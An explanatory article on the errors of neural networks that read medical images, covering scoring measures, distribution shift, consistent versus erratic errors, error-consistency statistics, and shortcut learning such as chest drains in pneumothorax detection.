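# Consistent and erratic errors of neural networks that read medical images

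## How an image classifier reads a scan and how it is scored

An image classifier for radiology is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It takes in a scan and returns an answer such as "fracture" or "no fracture". Some of these networks get nearly every case in a test right and still miss a case that any radiologist would catch.

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) compared a neural network with five radiologists on 400 X-rays of the hip. The network had the better scores, but one of its few misses was a fracture in which the bone had moved well out of line. Understanding how a network can score better and still miss such a fracture requires knowing how it turns an image into an answer and what the usual scores measure.

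### From radiograph to answer

A digital radiograph is a grid of brightness values, often more than two thousand pixels on a side. Most classifiers work on a smaller copy and never receive the detail that shrinking removes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks to detect 14 findings in chest radiographs. Their software first reduced every image to 320 by 320 pixels with 256 levels of grey. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, kept 1,024 by 1,024 pixels for a commercial chest system in Thailand to avoid losing small nodules and early tuberculosis.

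The copy then passes through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, long the most common design for this work, most layers hold many filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3, set during training rather than by an engineer. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the filter number at the same position, adds up the products and moves on to the next patch. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a bright vertical edge, and the layer typically sets negative sums to zero. Every few layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value from each small neighbourhood. Later layers apply their own filters to these results, which lets them respond to arrangements of edges and then to larger shapes. Erickson, Korfiatis and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning in Radiology*,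 put the usual depth at 30 to 150 layers.

The convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues turns a radiograph into a 10-by-10 grid with 1,024 values at each point. It averages each of the 1,024 values over the grid and, for each finding, computes a weighted sum z of these averages. The function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into a score between 0 and 1. Their other network, a vision transformer, divides the image into 400 square patches and relates them to one another, then produces the same kind of score.

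To turn a score into a yes-or-no answer, somebody has to choose the operating point, the score above which the output counts as positive. For the hip network it was 0.62, so a hip that scores 0.63 counts as fractured and one that scores 0.61 does not, although their scores are nearly the same. The score also looks more like a probability than it is. Chapagai and colleagues gave positive examples of most findings eight times the normal weight in training to make up for their rarity, and this kind of weighting pushes scores upward.

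### Training images and held-out patients

During training, the network scores images already labeled 1 for diseased or 0 for healthy. A formula called the loss measures how far the score p is from the label, using −log p for a diseased image and −log(1 − p) for a healthy one. A diseased image with a score of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and the same image with a score of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The training software then slightly adjusts the numbers in the network to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection, which for Chapagai and colleagues was 76,491 radiographs. The network can learn to rely on anything in the image that lowers the average loss, whether or not a radiologist would rely on it.

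Erickson and colleagues imagine a small set of liver scans in which most of the malignant masses happen to be in men and most of the benign ones in women. A network large enough to pick out every organ in the abdomen might then use the prostate as a sign of liver cancer. It would do well on the training scans and badly on other patients' scans. This is overfitting, and the standard guard against it is a test set, a group of images kept out of training.

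The images have to be divided by patient, so that no patient appears in both the training set and the test set. Two films of the same hip share the shape of the bone and much else, so a network trained on one has an unfair advantage when tested on the other. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained their network on 45,786 hip images and tested it on other patients. Developers usually hold back a third group, the validation set, to choose the operating point, so that the test set does not influence any choice.

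Labels need as much scrutiny as scores. In the hip study, they came from X-ray reports, follow-up scans and surgical records, and surgeons had operated on 91.4% of the fractures in the pool that the test cases came from, so a miss in that study is almost certainly real. Chapagai and colleagues trained their network on chest labels produced by software that searched radiologists' reports, so some of the network's apparent false alarms are probably real findings that the labels left out.

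### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The hip test had 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without. At the operating point of 0.62 the network's answers fell out like this:

| | Network: fracture | Network: no fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture present | 191 | 9 | 200 |
| No fracture | 1 | 199 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the network labels positive, here 191 of 200, or 95.5%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels negative, here 199 of 200, or 99.5%. Neither depends on the proportion of diseased cases in the test, but the chance that a positive result is correct does. In the emergency department's own mix of cases, where 14% of the hips had a fracture, sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 99.1%. By those figures, about one positive result in 18 is a false alarm, compared with one in 192 in the table.

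At a lower threshold, the network catches more fractures but raises more false alarms. To measure performance without choosing a single threshold, researchers report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate across all thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

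The hip network's AUC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969. With 200 cases on each side, there are 40,000 possible pairs of one fractured and one healthy hip, so an AUC of 0.994 means that the network ranked all but about 240 pairs correctly. If it had ranked 199 fractures perfectly but scored the most obvious fracture in the set below every healthy hip, it would have misordered 200 pairs. Its AUC would then have been 0.995, only 0.005 below a perfect score, even though a single case cannot be ranked any worse.

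### What an average leaves out

All three measures are averages that weight every case equally. The table would be the same whether the nine missed fractures were hairline cracks or complete breaks, because it counts the errors without identifying the cases.

Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities within each group of diseased cases, weighted by each group's share of those cases. If one kind of fracture makes up 3% of the diseased cases and the network misses every one, overall sensitivity drops by at most three percentage points, which is about the difference between a good published result and a slightly better one.

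Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five small open models that take an image with a question and reply in words. Two of them recognised none of 432 collapsed lungs, though one of these found 64% of infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung). In a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined every collapse, they again recognised none of 432, including none of the 144 largest. These two models were poor overall, with accuracies of 53% and 52% where guessing gives 50%, so their averages gave some sign of a problem. MedGemma, the best of the five, had an accuracy of 70%, but that average doesn't show how much its performance varied between diagnoses. It found 95% of cases of atelectasis (a partial loss of air from the lung) but wrongly reported it in 68% of the people without it, and it found only 38%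 of the collapsed lungs.

Two misses can also differ in kind. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a pilot with 21 CT scans and a detector of lung nodules.

One scan in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) produced no detections under any of five test conditions, while another produced confident detections in the wrong places. Both errors lower sensitivity, but a hospital would need a different remedy for each. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues for reporting results separately by subgroup, tied to thresholds that matter in the clinic. This helps with subgroups that someone has already identified.

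### Images unlike the training data

Many errors occur because the new images differ from the ones the network trained on, which is called distribution shift. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) distinguishes corruption shift (damage to the image, such as blur or noise), manifestation shift (variants of a disease that were absent from training) and acquisition shift (new hospitals with other scanners and routines).

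When a classifier moves to a new hospital, it often ranks cases nearly as well as before, but its old threshold no longer works well. On 81 hip images from Stanford, the Adelaide network still had an AUC of 0.980, but at the threshold of 0.62 it caught 30 of the 40 fractures (75%). The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back to 97.4%, at a specificity of 87.8%. They believed this was the first report of such behaviour in medical AI, and others have since reported it too. When Chamveha and colleagues took their chest system from its home hospital to 13 others, mean AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.970 and mean sensitivity from 92% to 82%. One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks had a sensitivity of 42% for fluid in the lungs, which fell to under 1% at a new hospital, where its AUC was 0.83. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if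 they all fall without changing order. A hospital can correct much of this problem by choosing a new threshold based on its own patients.

Other errors occur on images just like the training images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call these inlier misclassifications in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They suggest that such errors may occur because the image lacks the evidence, the network fits the data poorly, or the images vary in a way that nobody has yet thought to treat as a shift. The nine missed fractures in Adelaide belong here, since the test patients came from the same hospital and years as the training patients. A change of scanner cannot explain errors of this kind, which include the puzzling misses of obvious findings.

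How much a shift in the data matters varies with the task. Bungert and colleagues measured the error rate as they successively discarded the least confident answers, then averaged the results. For chest radiographs, this average was 15.3% with no shift and 23.1% at a new hospital, so most of the error was present without a shift. For photographs of skin lesions, it was 0.5% with no shift and 49.3% on lesion types missing from the training data. The border between errors inside and outside the training distribution is also partly a matter of choice. A rare bone disease that appears in a handful of training images is formally inside the distribution but in practice close to outside it.

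### Near-duplicates and typical cases

A near-duplicate is an image that a radiologist would treat as the same as another, such as a second exposure taken minutes later. If the network gives the two images different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and no difference in the disease can explain the discrepancy.

Researchers obtain near-duplicates in two ways. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term Reproducibility of Pulmonary Nodule and Mass Detection in Chest Radiographs*, collected 121 pairs of chest radiographs, each pair from one patient within one week, and had expert thoracic radiologists confirm that the disease had not changed. Breathing, posture, position and machine settings could still differ. Some of the second films were also blurred because staff had taken them in emergencies, so a strict reader might not count those pairs as the same image. Kale and Bajwa instead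 made copies with a rotation of up to 2 degrees, a change in brightness of up to 5% and mild file compression. This guarantees that the disease is the same, but the copies contain only the changes that the researchers thought of. Real pairs are a harder test and closer to what happens in a hospital. Edited copies can be too easy because many developers train their networks on similar ones. Chapagai and colleagues, for example, trained on copies rotated by up to 14.4 degrees and brightened or darkened by up to 15%, which teaches a network to ignore exactly these edits.

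A typical case shows the textbook appearance of the disease and is easy for trained readers. Someone also has to decide which cases are typical, preferably before seeing the network's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to find something unusual about every case it missed. In the hip study, a radiologist defined the grades of displacement in advance. "Subtle" meant little or no step in the hard outer layer of the bone, "mild" a step of up to the thickness of that layer, "moderate" a shift of up to half the width of the bone, and "severe" anything beyond that. Other datasets combine several readers' opinions. In the lung-nodule collection that Bungert and colleagues used, four readers rated each nodule from 1 to 5 for malignancy, and the researchers counted an average above 2 as malignant, which included many nodules the readers were unsure about.

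Cases with a textbook appearance are usually, but not always, easy to read. The five radiologists had an AUC of 0.990 on moderately displaced fractures and 0.946 on the 74 severely displaced ones, so a large displacement alone does not prove that readers found a case easy. The safest evidence that a case is typical is that it matches a description fixed beforehand and that readers are recorded as having read it correctly.

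## Telling consistent, erratic and random errors apart

A trained network is a fixed set of numbers and a fixed sequence of arithmetic. If a hospital runs the same X-ray file through it twice, the two scores will normally match to the last decimal place. If the network misses a fracture on the first run, it will miss it on every later run. Random error is chance variation that is independent from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings removes it. Averaging the network's scores for the same file leaves its error unchanged because the scores are identical.

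### Why an erratic error is not a random error

Human errors are partly random. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with neural networks at naming objects in pictures, and warned that volunteers may lapse more often as they tire towards the end of a session. They recommended a new random order for each volunteer, because if everyone saw the pictures in the same order, everyone would lapse on the same late ones, and the effect of tiredness would look like a property of the pictures. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a survey of 6,695 physicians that linked burnout and fatigue to self-reported major errors, though self-reports can't show how many missed findings are due to tiredness. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule at the end of a shift may well see it the next morning, whereas the network will give the same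 answer each time it reads the same file.

Some AI systems are random by design. Language models, for example, usually pick each word partly by chance, so two runs on the same input can disagree. *Confidence-Gated Cloud-Edge Cascade Triage via Variational Risk Minimization for Medical Imaging* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that judges how urgent a chest X-ray is from the film and a language model's report on it. The paper shows four reports for one patient with clear lungs, of which two described clear lungs and two described a shadow in the right lower lobe. In about 200 cases where at least one report contained an invented finding, the network was wrong 42.5% of the time when it used one report per case. Averaging its answers over five reports lowered the error rate to 14.6%, and averaging over ten lowered it to 8.5%. Random error shrinks in this way with averaging.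 The errors that remained at ten reports are some mixture of chance that more averaging would remove and mistakes that most of the reports shared.

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time it reads the same image, so its errors are not random. They are erratic when they vary without an apparent pattern among similar images, or among networks that perform equally well. For example, a network may detect a tumour in one image and miss it in a near-duplicate. The pixels determine both answers, and anyone who runs the network on the two files can reproduce them. Similarly, nobody has found a pattern in the digits of pi, yet the thousandth digit is the same every time someone computes it.

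Random errors are manageable because they are independent, so their rate across a thousand patients stays close to the average from week to week. The rate of erratic errors may be less steady. If a scanner's new software slightly alters every image, the network's answers on many borderline cases could change in the same week.

An error counts as erratic when no known property of the case predicts it, so its classification can change as people discover more properties that matter. For example, a network might miss thirty collapsed lungs for no apparent reason until somebody notices that none of the thirty patients had a chest drain. The errors would then count as consistent, even though neither the network nor the images had changed.

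Whether an error is consistent or erratic depends on what is being compared, and the same error can be both. A network might miss an obvious hip fracture on every repeat X-ray of one patient but catch the fracture in every other patient whose hip looks similar. That error is consistent across images of the same patient but erratic across similar patients.

### Variance between cases and within them

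With several images of each case, a validation team can measure how far misses recur on the same patient. Let M be 1 when the network misses the disease on an image and 0 when it catches it. Let p_i be the chance of a miss on an image of case i, and let p be the average of p_i over all the cases. The chance here comes from which exposure the radiographer happens to take, since the network itself is fixed. The variance of M, its average squared distance from its mean, is p(1 − p), and it splits exactly into two parts:

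p(1 − p) = variance of p_i between cases + average of p_i(1 − p_i) within cases

The variance between cases equals the average of p_i² minus p², and the variance within cases equals p minus the average of p_i². Their sum is p − p². The between-case variance is large when the network almost always misses some cases and almost never misses the rest. The within-case variance is large when the network's answer changes from one image of a patient to the next.

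Take ten tumours with ten images each, and a network that misses 10% of the images. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 however the misses fall, but its division depends on the pattern:

| Pattern of misses | Variance between tumours | Variance within tumours | Chance of missing a tumour on both of two images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tumour missed every time, nine never | 0.09 | 0 | 10% |
| Two tumours with a 50% chance of a miss on each image, eight never missed | 0.04 | 0.05 | 5% |
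| Every image with an independent 10% chance of a miss | 0 | 0.09 | 1% |

The last column is the average of p_i², which equals p² plus the variance between cases. When all the misses fall on one tumour, this is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so a second image exposes the patient to more radiation without lowering the miss rate. A second image cuts the miss rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, if every image has an independent 10% chance of a miss. But if the hospital calls a patient positive whenever either image is positive, an independent false alarm rate of 5% per image becomes 9.75% per patient.

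Even if all tumours are equally likely to be missed, some will be missed more often than others by chance, which complicates estimating the split from real images. If each tumour appears in ten images and every image has a 10% chance of a miss, about a third of the tumours will have no misses and about a quarter will have two or more. A team that took these raw miss rates at face value would attribute about a tenth of the variance to differences between tumours, when there are none. With two images per tumour, the usual number in practice, it would attribute about half. The team has to subtract the variance expected from chance alone before concluding that some tumours are harder than others.

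The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between cases. In the model of repeated yes-or-no ratings in *Interval estimation and optimal design for the within-subject coefficient of variation*, it is also the correlation between two ratings of the same case. It is 1 for the single tumour that the network always misses, 0.44 for the two tumours that it has an even chance of missing, and 0 for the evenly scattered misses. *Comparing repeatability metrics for quantitative susceptibility mapping in the head and neck* quotes a rule of thumb that a value above 0.75 is good and one above 0.9 is excellent. This rule makes sense for measurements such as the iron content of tissue, but applied to misses, it would rate a network that overlooks the same tumour ten times out of ten as excellent.

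### Error consistency between two readers

The same arithmetic applies when the second opinion comes from another reader. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked it out at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, for engineers who hoped that programs written separately to one specification would rarely fail together. For each input, they considered the proportion of all possible programs that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of that proportion across inputs. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, even programmers who work separately will produce shared failures, because most of them make mistakes on the hard inputs. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which 27 such programs were each tested a million times and failed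 together far more often than independence predicted.

To measure this for any two readers, Geirhos and colleagues used a statistic called Cohen's kappa and applied it to errors. Two readers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Error consistency is the agreement beyond that, as a fraction of the most there could be:

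kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two readers are each wrong on 10% of cases, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 0.86 of the cases, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22. In a set of 100 cases, both are right on 83, and each makes 7 errors that the other avoids. They share 3 errors, compared with the 1 expected if their errors were independent.

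Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa as a rate of copying. When two readers are equally accurate, kappa is the proportion of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap, if the remaining answers were independent. A kappa of 0.22 therefore corresponds to copying 22% of the time. Kappa is also related to the variance split. If the two "readers" are one network looking at two images of each diseased case, with the same miss rate on both, kappa equals the share of the variance that lies between cases.

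*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes the usual study of a single observer as one in which the same person assesses the same patients again and only the time has changed. A network that rereads the same stored file will agree with itself perfectly, which gives no information, so the file has to change too.

High overall agreement can also hide a large overlap in errors, since most of it comes from cases that both readers get right. Amoei and colleagues give an invented audit of 1,000 patients in which only the doctor is wrong on 8%, only the language model on 6%, and both on 1.5%. Their agreement is again 0.86, but their total error rates of 9.5% and 7.5% put the agreement expected by chance at 0.844, so kappa is only 0.10. Double errors are still 2.1 times as common as they would be if the two erred independently (0.71%). This ratio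 is more useful than kappa to a hospital that wants one reader to catch the other's errors, because neither reader catches a double error.

Kappa is unstable when errors are few. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports a pilot with 30 cases.

In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the software did poorly on 7 of 30 cases and more than half of the readers were wrong on 6, with one case in common. These counts give a kappa of −0.08, but one more shared case would have made it +0.12. Thirty cases are therefore too few to show whether the software and the radiologists complement each other, as a negative kappa might suggest. Klein and colleagues found by simulation that even with 400 images the 95% interval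 for kappa spans about 0.2. Amoei and colleagues calculated what it would take to show that two readers err on the same case less than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. At the error rates in their hypothetical audit, a truly independent pair would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. If one reader errs on 10% of cases and another on 2%, kappa can't exceed 0.31, even if the worse reader also errs on every case the better one gets wrong. Kappa also doesn't account for which wrong answer a reader gave, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. This doesn't matter when the only answers are "fracture" and "no fracture", but two readers choosing among eight possible diagnoses for a skin lesion can both be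 wrong and still disagree.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Two networks of quite different design had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, while pairs of people averaged 0.33 and one of the networks had a kappa of 0.07 with people. A second network of the same general kind may therefore be a poor check on the first. Newer vision models have had higher kappas with people, from 0.15 to 0.45, though on the different images of *LAION-C* (2025).

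### Shared misses in pictures of skin lesions

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether and why different networks misread the same medical images. They used dermatoscopic pictures (magnified photographs of skin lesions) and five convolutional networks of different designs. They trained each design five times, holding out a different fifth of the collection each time, so every picture received five diagnoses from networks that had not trained on it.

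All five designs got the same 823 pictures wrong. To find out how many shared errors chance would produce, the researchers ran a permutation test. They kept each design's number of errors fixed, assigned those errors to pictures at random, and counted the pictures that all five designs got wrong. In 100,000 repetitions, the count was typically between 0 and 3 and never came near 823.

The result rules out chance only in a narrow sense, because the test assumed that all pictures are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee argued that any variation in difficulty produces extra shared errors, and the effect can be large. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pictures have a 5% chance of an error, the other 100 have a 60% chance, and five networks err independently on each picture. On average, all five will err on about 8 of the same pictures. If the same errors were spread evenly over the whole set, the expected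 number would be 0.013, about 600 times fewer. The 823 shared errors are therefore real and far from random, but they could come from blurred pictures, a rare form of a disease, or a gap in the training collection that all five designs shared. Cino and colleagues list such possibilities.

Cino and colleagues therefore had six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnose 190 of the hard pictures and 80 that every network had right. Among the pictures with a usable majority diagnosis, the dermatologists were right on 49 of 74 easy ones (66%) and 45 of 152 hard ones (30%). They did worse on the hard pictures for all eight diagnoses, and they also agreed less with each other on those pictures. The researchers concluded that these cases reflect "intrinsic diagnostic complexity" more than the limits of the AI systems. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, at least for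 the 254 hard pictures whose labels the researchers could trace, because tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels.

Ambiguity plausibly explains many of the 152 pictures, but not all of them. Most dermatologists were right on 45 pictures that all five networks got wrong, including 31 of 58 melanomas. Their success on the melanomas only partly suggests that the pictures held enough information for an expert to make the diagnosis, because the dermatologists leaned towards melanoma, as careful doctors do. They also diagnosed it in 33 of the 94 hard pictures that showed something else. At that rate, a reader who couldn't tell the hard melanomas from the other hard lesions would have diagnosed about 20 of the 58 correctly. The evidence for a fault in the networks is therefore the other 11 or so melanomas, plus 14 correct answers on other lesions.

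The counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that image quality is a primary driver of the shared failures. The dermatologists struggled with 18 of the 270 pictures because of blur or other poor quality. Even if all 18 were among the 190 hard pictures, they would make up less than a tenth of them. The paper's conclusion leaves the cause open. A search for hair over the lesions also found several pictures of the same lesion, so the 823 pictures may represent fewer than 823 separate failures.

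Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested whether more varied networks make less similar errors on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They varied the design, the initial weights, the order of the training images and much else, but kappa between the resulting networks stayed around 0.7. Thirteen such networks were all right on 48.2% of the photographs and all wrong on 14.3%. When the researchers removed the photographs on which the networks were unanimous, kappa dropped, in many cases close to zero. Some of that drop is automatic, since removing unanimous answers removes agreements and no disagreements. But the drop fits the view that a core of very easy and very hard images produces most of the overlap.

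Meding and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs, one that the networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, and asked which was easier for a network. The volunteers chose correctly 81% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. People who know nothing about how the networks work can therefore see at least part of what makes those photographs hard. But a photograph that looks hard for a network to classify isn't necessarily ambiguous, since a person can recognize that an odd camera angle will cause problems and still name the object easily.

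Testing more networks on one collection will not separate a hard image from a faulty network, then, if all of them learned from similar material. Two further comparisons would do more. Networks trained on pictures from elsewhere would reveal gaps in the original collection, and a fresh photograph of the same lesion would reveal whether the trouble lay in that one picture. Where experts read the image correctly and the networks do not, the network becomes the likelier culprit, provided that the experts were not simply inclined to give that answer. (Philosophers who write about "strange error" have such cases in mind.)

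### Two hundred chest X-ray errors sorted by hand

Yang and colleagues reviewed 200 errors made by their system for ranking emergency chest X-rays, looking for errors that repeatedly went in the same direction. In 31% of the cases, the system had mistaken tubes, a rotated patient or an underexposed film for acute disease. It had marked old, stable changes as urgent in another 36%, and a small amount of fluid around the lung in 21%. The remaining 12% (24 films) were one-off errors with nothing obvious in common.

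The estimate that seven in eight errors were consistent and one in eight erratic is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues give no rule for assigning a film to a group and report no second reader who repeated the sorting. A stricter sorter might have left far more than 12% of the errors ungrouped, and so counted them as erratic.

The three patterns also cover only false alarms, although misses are the errors that a triage system most needs to avoid. The system did miss urgent cases, including about 270 of 891 acute pneumonias by the paper's recall figure. At the operating point where sensitivity and specificity were nearly equal (78.4% and 79.2%), with 23.4% of films urgent, about a quarter of all errors would be misses. A representative sample of 200 errors would therefore include about 48 misses, twice as many films as the one-off group contains. Either the sample held unusually few misses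 or the analysis left most of them out.

The largest group is different because telling whether a shadow is old or new often requires an earlier film or the patient's history, and the network receives neither. For some findings, the researchers' software had set the "urgent" label by searching the radiologist's report for words such as "new" or "worsening", so even a perfect reader could not always infer the label from the single film. These errors are consistent because they share a property that anyone can describe. A better network would not necessarily correct them, but supplying the earlier film might.

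The finding about tubes and poor exposures needs a comparison group, because emergency patients often have tubes and are often hard to position. The presence of these features in 31% of the errors would indicate a real weakness if only 10% of the correctly handled films showed them, but not if 31% did. Two readers could check this by sorting the 200 errors together with 200 correct answers, using a written rule and without knowing which films the network had got wrong.

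## Why a network fails on a whole group of cases

A diagnostic label usually covers several appearances. "Lung cancer", for example, includes solid and partly solid tumours, some in the middle of the chest and some at the edge of the lung. A network trained only on that label may do badly on one of these appearances, and nobody will notice if the test images have no more detailed labels. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. An unlabelled group on which the network does worse is called a hidden subgroup, and the network's errors on it are consistent.

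### How training neglects a subgroup

Training lowers the average loss, so a subgroup counts only in proportion to its size. Suppose that 95% of the diseased images show a common appearance, which the network scores at 0.90, and 5% show a rare one, which it scores at 0.20. Raising the common score to 0.95 would lower the average loss by 0.051. Raising the rare score to 0.50 would lower it by only 0.046, even though this would help far more patients who are at risk of a miss. A large network can in principle raise both scores, but it has few rare examples to learn from.

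Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected networks to fail on hidden subgroups where cases are rare, labels are often wrong, signs of disease are subtle, or the network can use a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease.

Researchers tested the effects of rarity and wrong labels on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower classes of equal size. They trained a network only on the broad classes and measured its accuracy on each narrow one. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 percentage points lower than on its broad class. When they shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class, the variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance can't explain most of the differences.

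Removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training set lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. In a separate test, mislabeling a quarter of the mountain pictures lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73% and accuracy on their broad class from 87% to 82%. Mislabeling the same share of dolphin pictures lowered accuracy on dolphins by only five points, so wrong labels don't harm every group equally.

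In the medical tests, a radiologist added the finer labels. The Adelaide hip network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It therefore missed about 12 fractures, of which about 7 were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases. It detected all but one of the 228 severely displaced fractures (99.6%). Grouping the fractures by displacement shows that the network is weaker on subtle fractures, but doesn't explain why it missed that severe one.

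A network can do badly on a subgroup even when that subgroup is common. Researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases from MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal, and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for worn joints. Worn joints were much more common than implants, but only 60% of the patients with worn joints had the label "abnormal", possibly because radiologists often leave such unimportant findings out of their reports. Metal is also bright and sharply outlined, whereas joint wear can be subtle.

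### The chest drain

The best-known shortcut concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain on the X-ray therefore usually means somebody has already diagnosed the condition. The drain is also easier to see than the faint edge of a partly collapsed lung.

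Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined an existing network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain, and then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the network reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the drain group and 60% in the other.

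If both groups are compared with the same X-rays of people without a collapsed lung, the overall AUC is the average of the two group AUCs, weighted by the number of collapsed lungs in each. The following table applies this to the same network in four imaginary test sets:

| Share of collapsed lungs with a drain | AUC with a drain | AUC without a drain | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |
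| 63% | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The overall AUC rises as the share of already treated patients in the test set grows, even though the network is unchanged. The top row is the relevant one for a hospital that wants an alarm for undiagnosed cases. An untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening and is also the textbook form of the disease.

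Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, which doesn't fit their overall AUC of 0.87. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) counted drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 collapsed lungs (63%) in the collection's standard test set. That share gives an overall AUC of 0.88, much closer to the published figure. The earlier team may have used a different selection of X-rays, but the gap in AUC between cases with and without drains doesn't depend on the share.

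The gap alone does not prove that the network used the drain, because untreated collapses may be smaller, and radiologists often miss small ones too. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested this explanation using records of the size of each collapse and the presence of drains. They used 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital, 760 of them with a collapsed lung. One of their networks had an AUC of 0.77 for collapses with a drain and 0.60 for those without. It could not tell untreated patients from people who had a drain but no collapse, whatever the size of the collapse. Small collapses can't explain that result, so the drain must have affected the scores. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, another network trained on the public collection also did poorly on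 untreated collapses of every size.

### Why using the drain lowers the loss

Training rewards a network for using the drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) explains this through calibration, the match between a score and the actual frequency of disease. Suppose that half the X-rays in the training set show a collapsed lung, and that a drain appears in 75% of those and 25% of the rest. Before anyone looks at the lung, the odds of a collapse are 3 to 1 with a drain and 1 to 3 without.

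Now suppose that a faint line in the lung triples the odds of a collapse. For a patient with a drain, the odds become 9 to 1 and the correct score is 0.90. For a patient without one, the odds become 1 to 1 and the correct score is 0.50. At an operating point of 0.60, the network would report the collapse in the treated patient and miss an identical one in the untreated patient. Both scores are correct for the training data, and a network that ignored the drain would have a higher loss.

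Kina and Petersen built training sets with this kind of imbalance. Their conventional network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together. On images where they did not, its AUC was 0.23, far below the 0.5 of random guessing. It usually ranked a patient with an untreated collapse below a person with a drain and no collapse. They then recalibrated the scores separately for X-rays with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Both AUCs became 0.73, so the network had learned something about the lung as well. Their test set had only 100 images. The method also works only if somebody already suspects that the drain affects the scores and can tell the software whether one is present.

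Another approach is to show the network where the disease is. Rueckel and colleagues trained a second network on X-rays in which people had outlined every collapse. Its AUC was 0.89 with tubes and 0.83 without, a much smaller gap than before. The outlines probably helped, but the second network was also trained on X-rays from more hospitals, including a small number from the hospital that supplied the test images.

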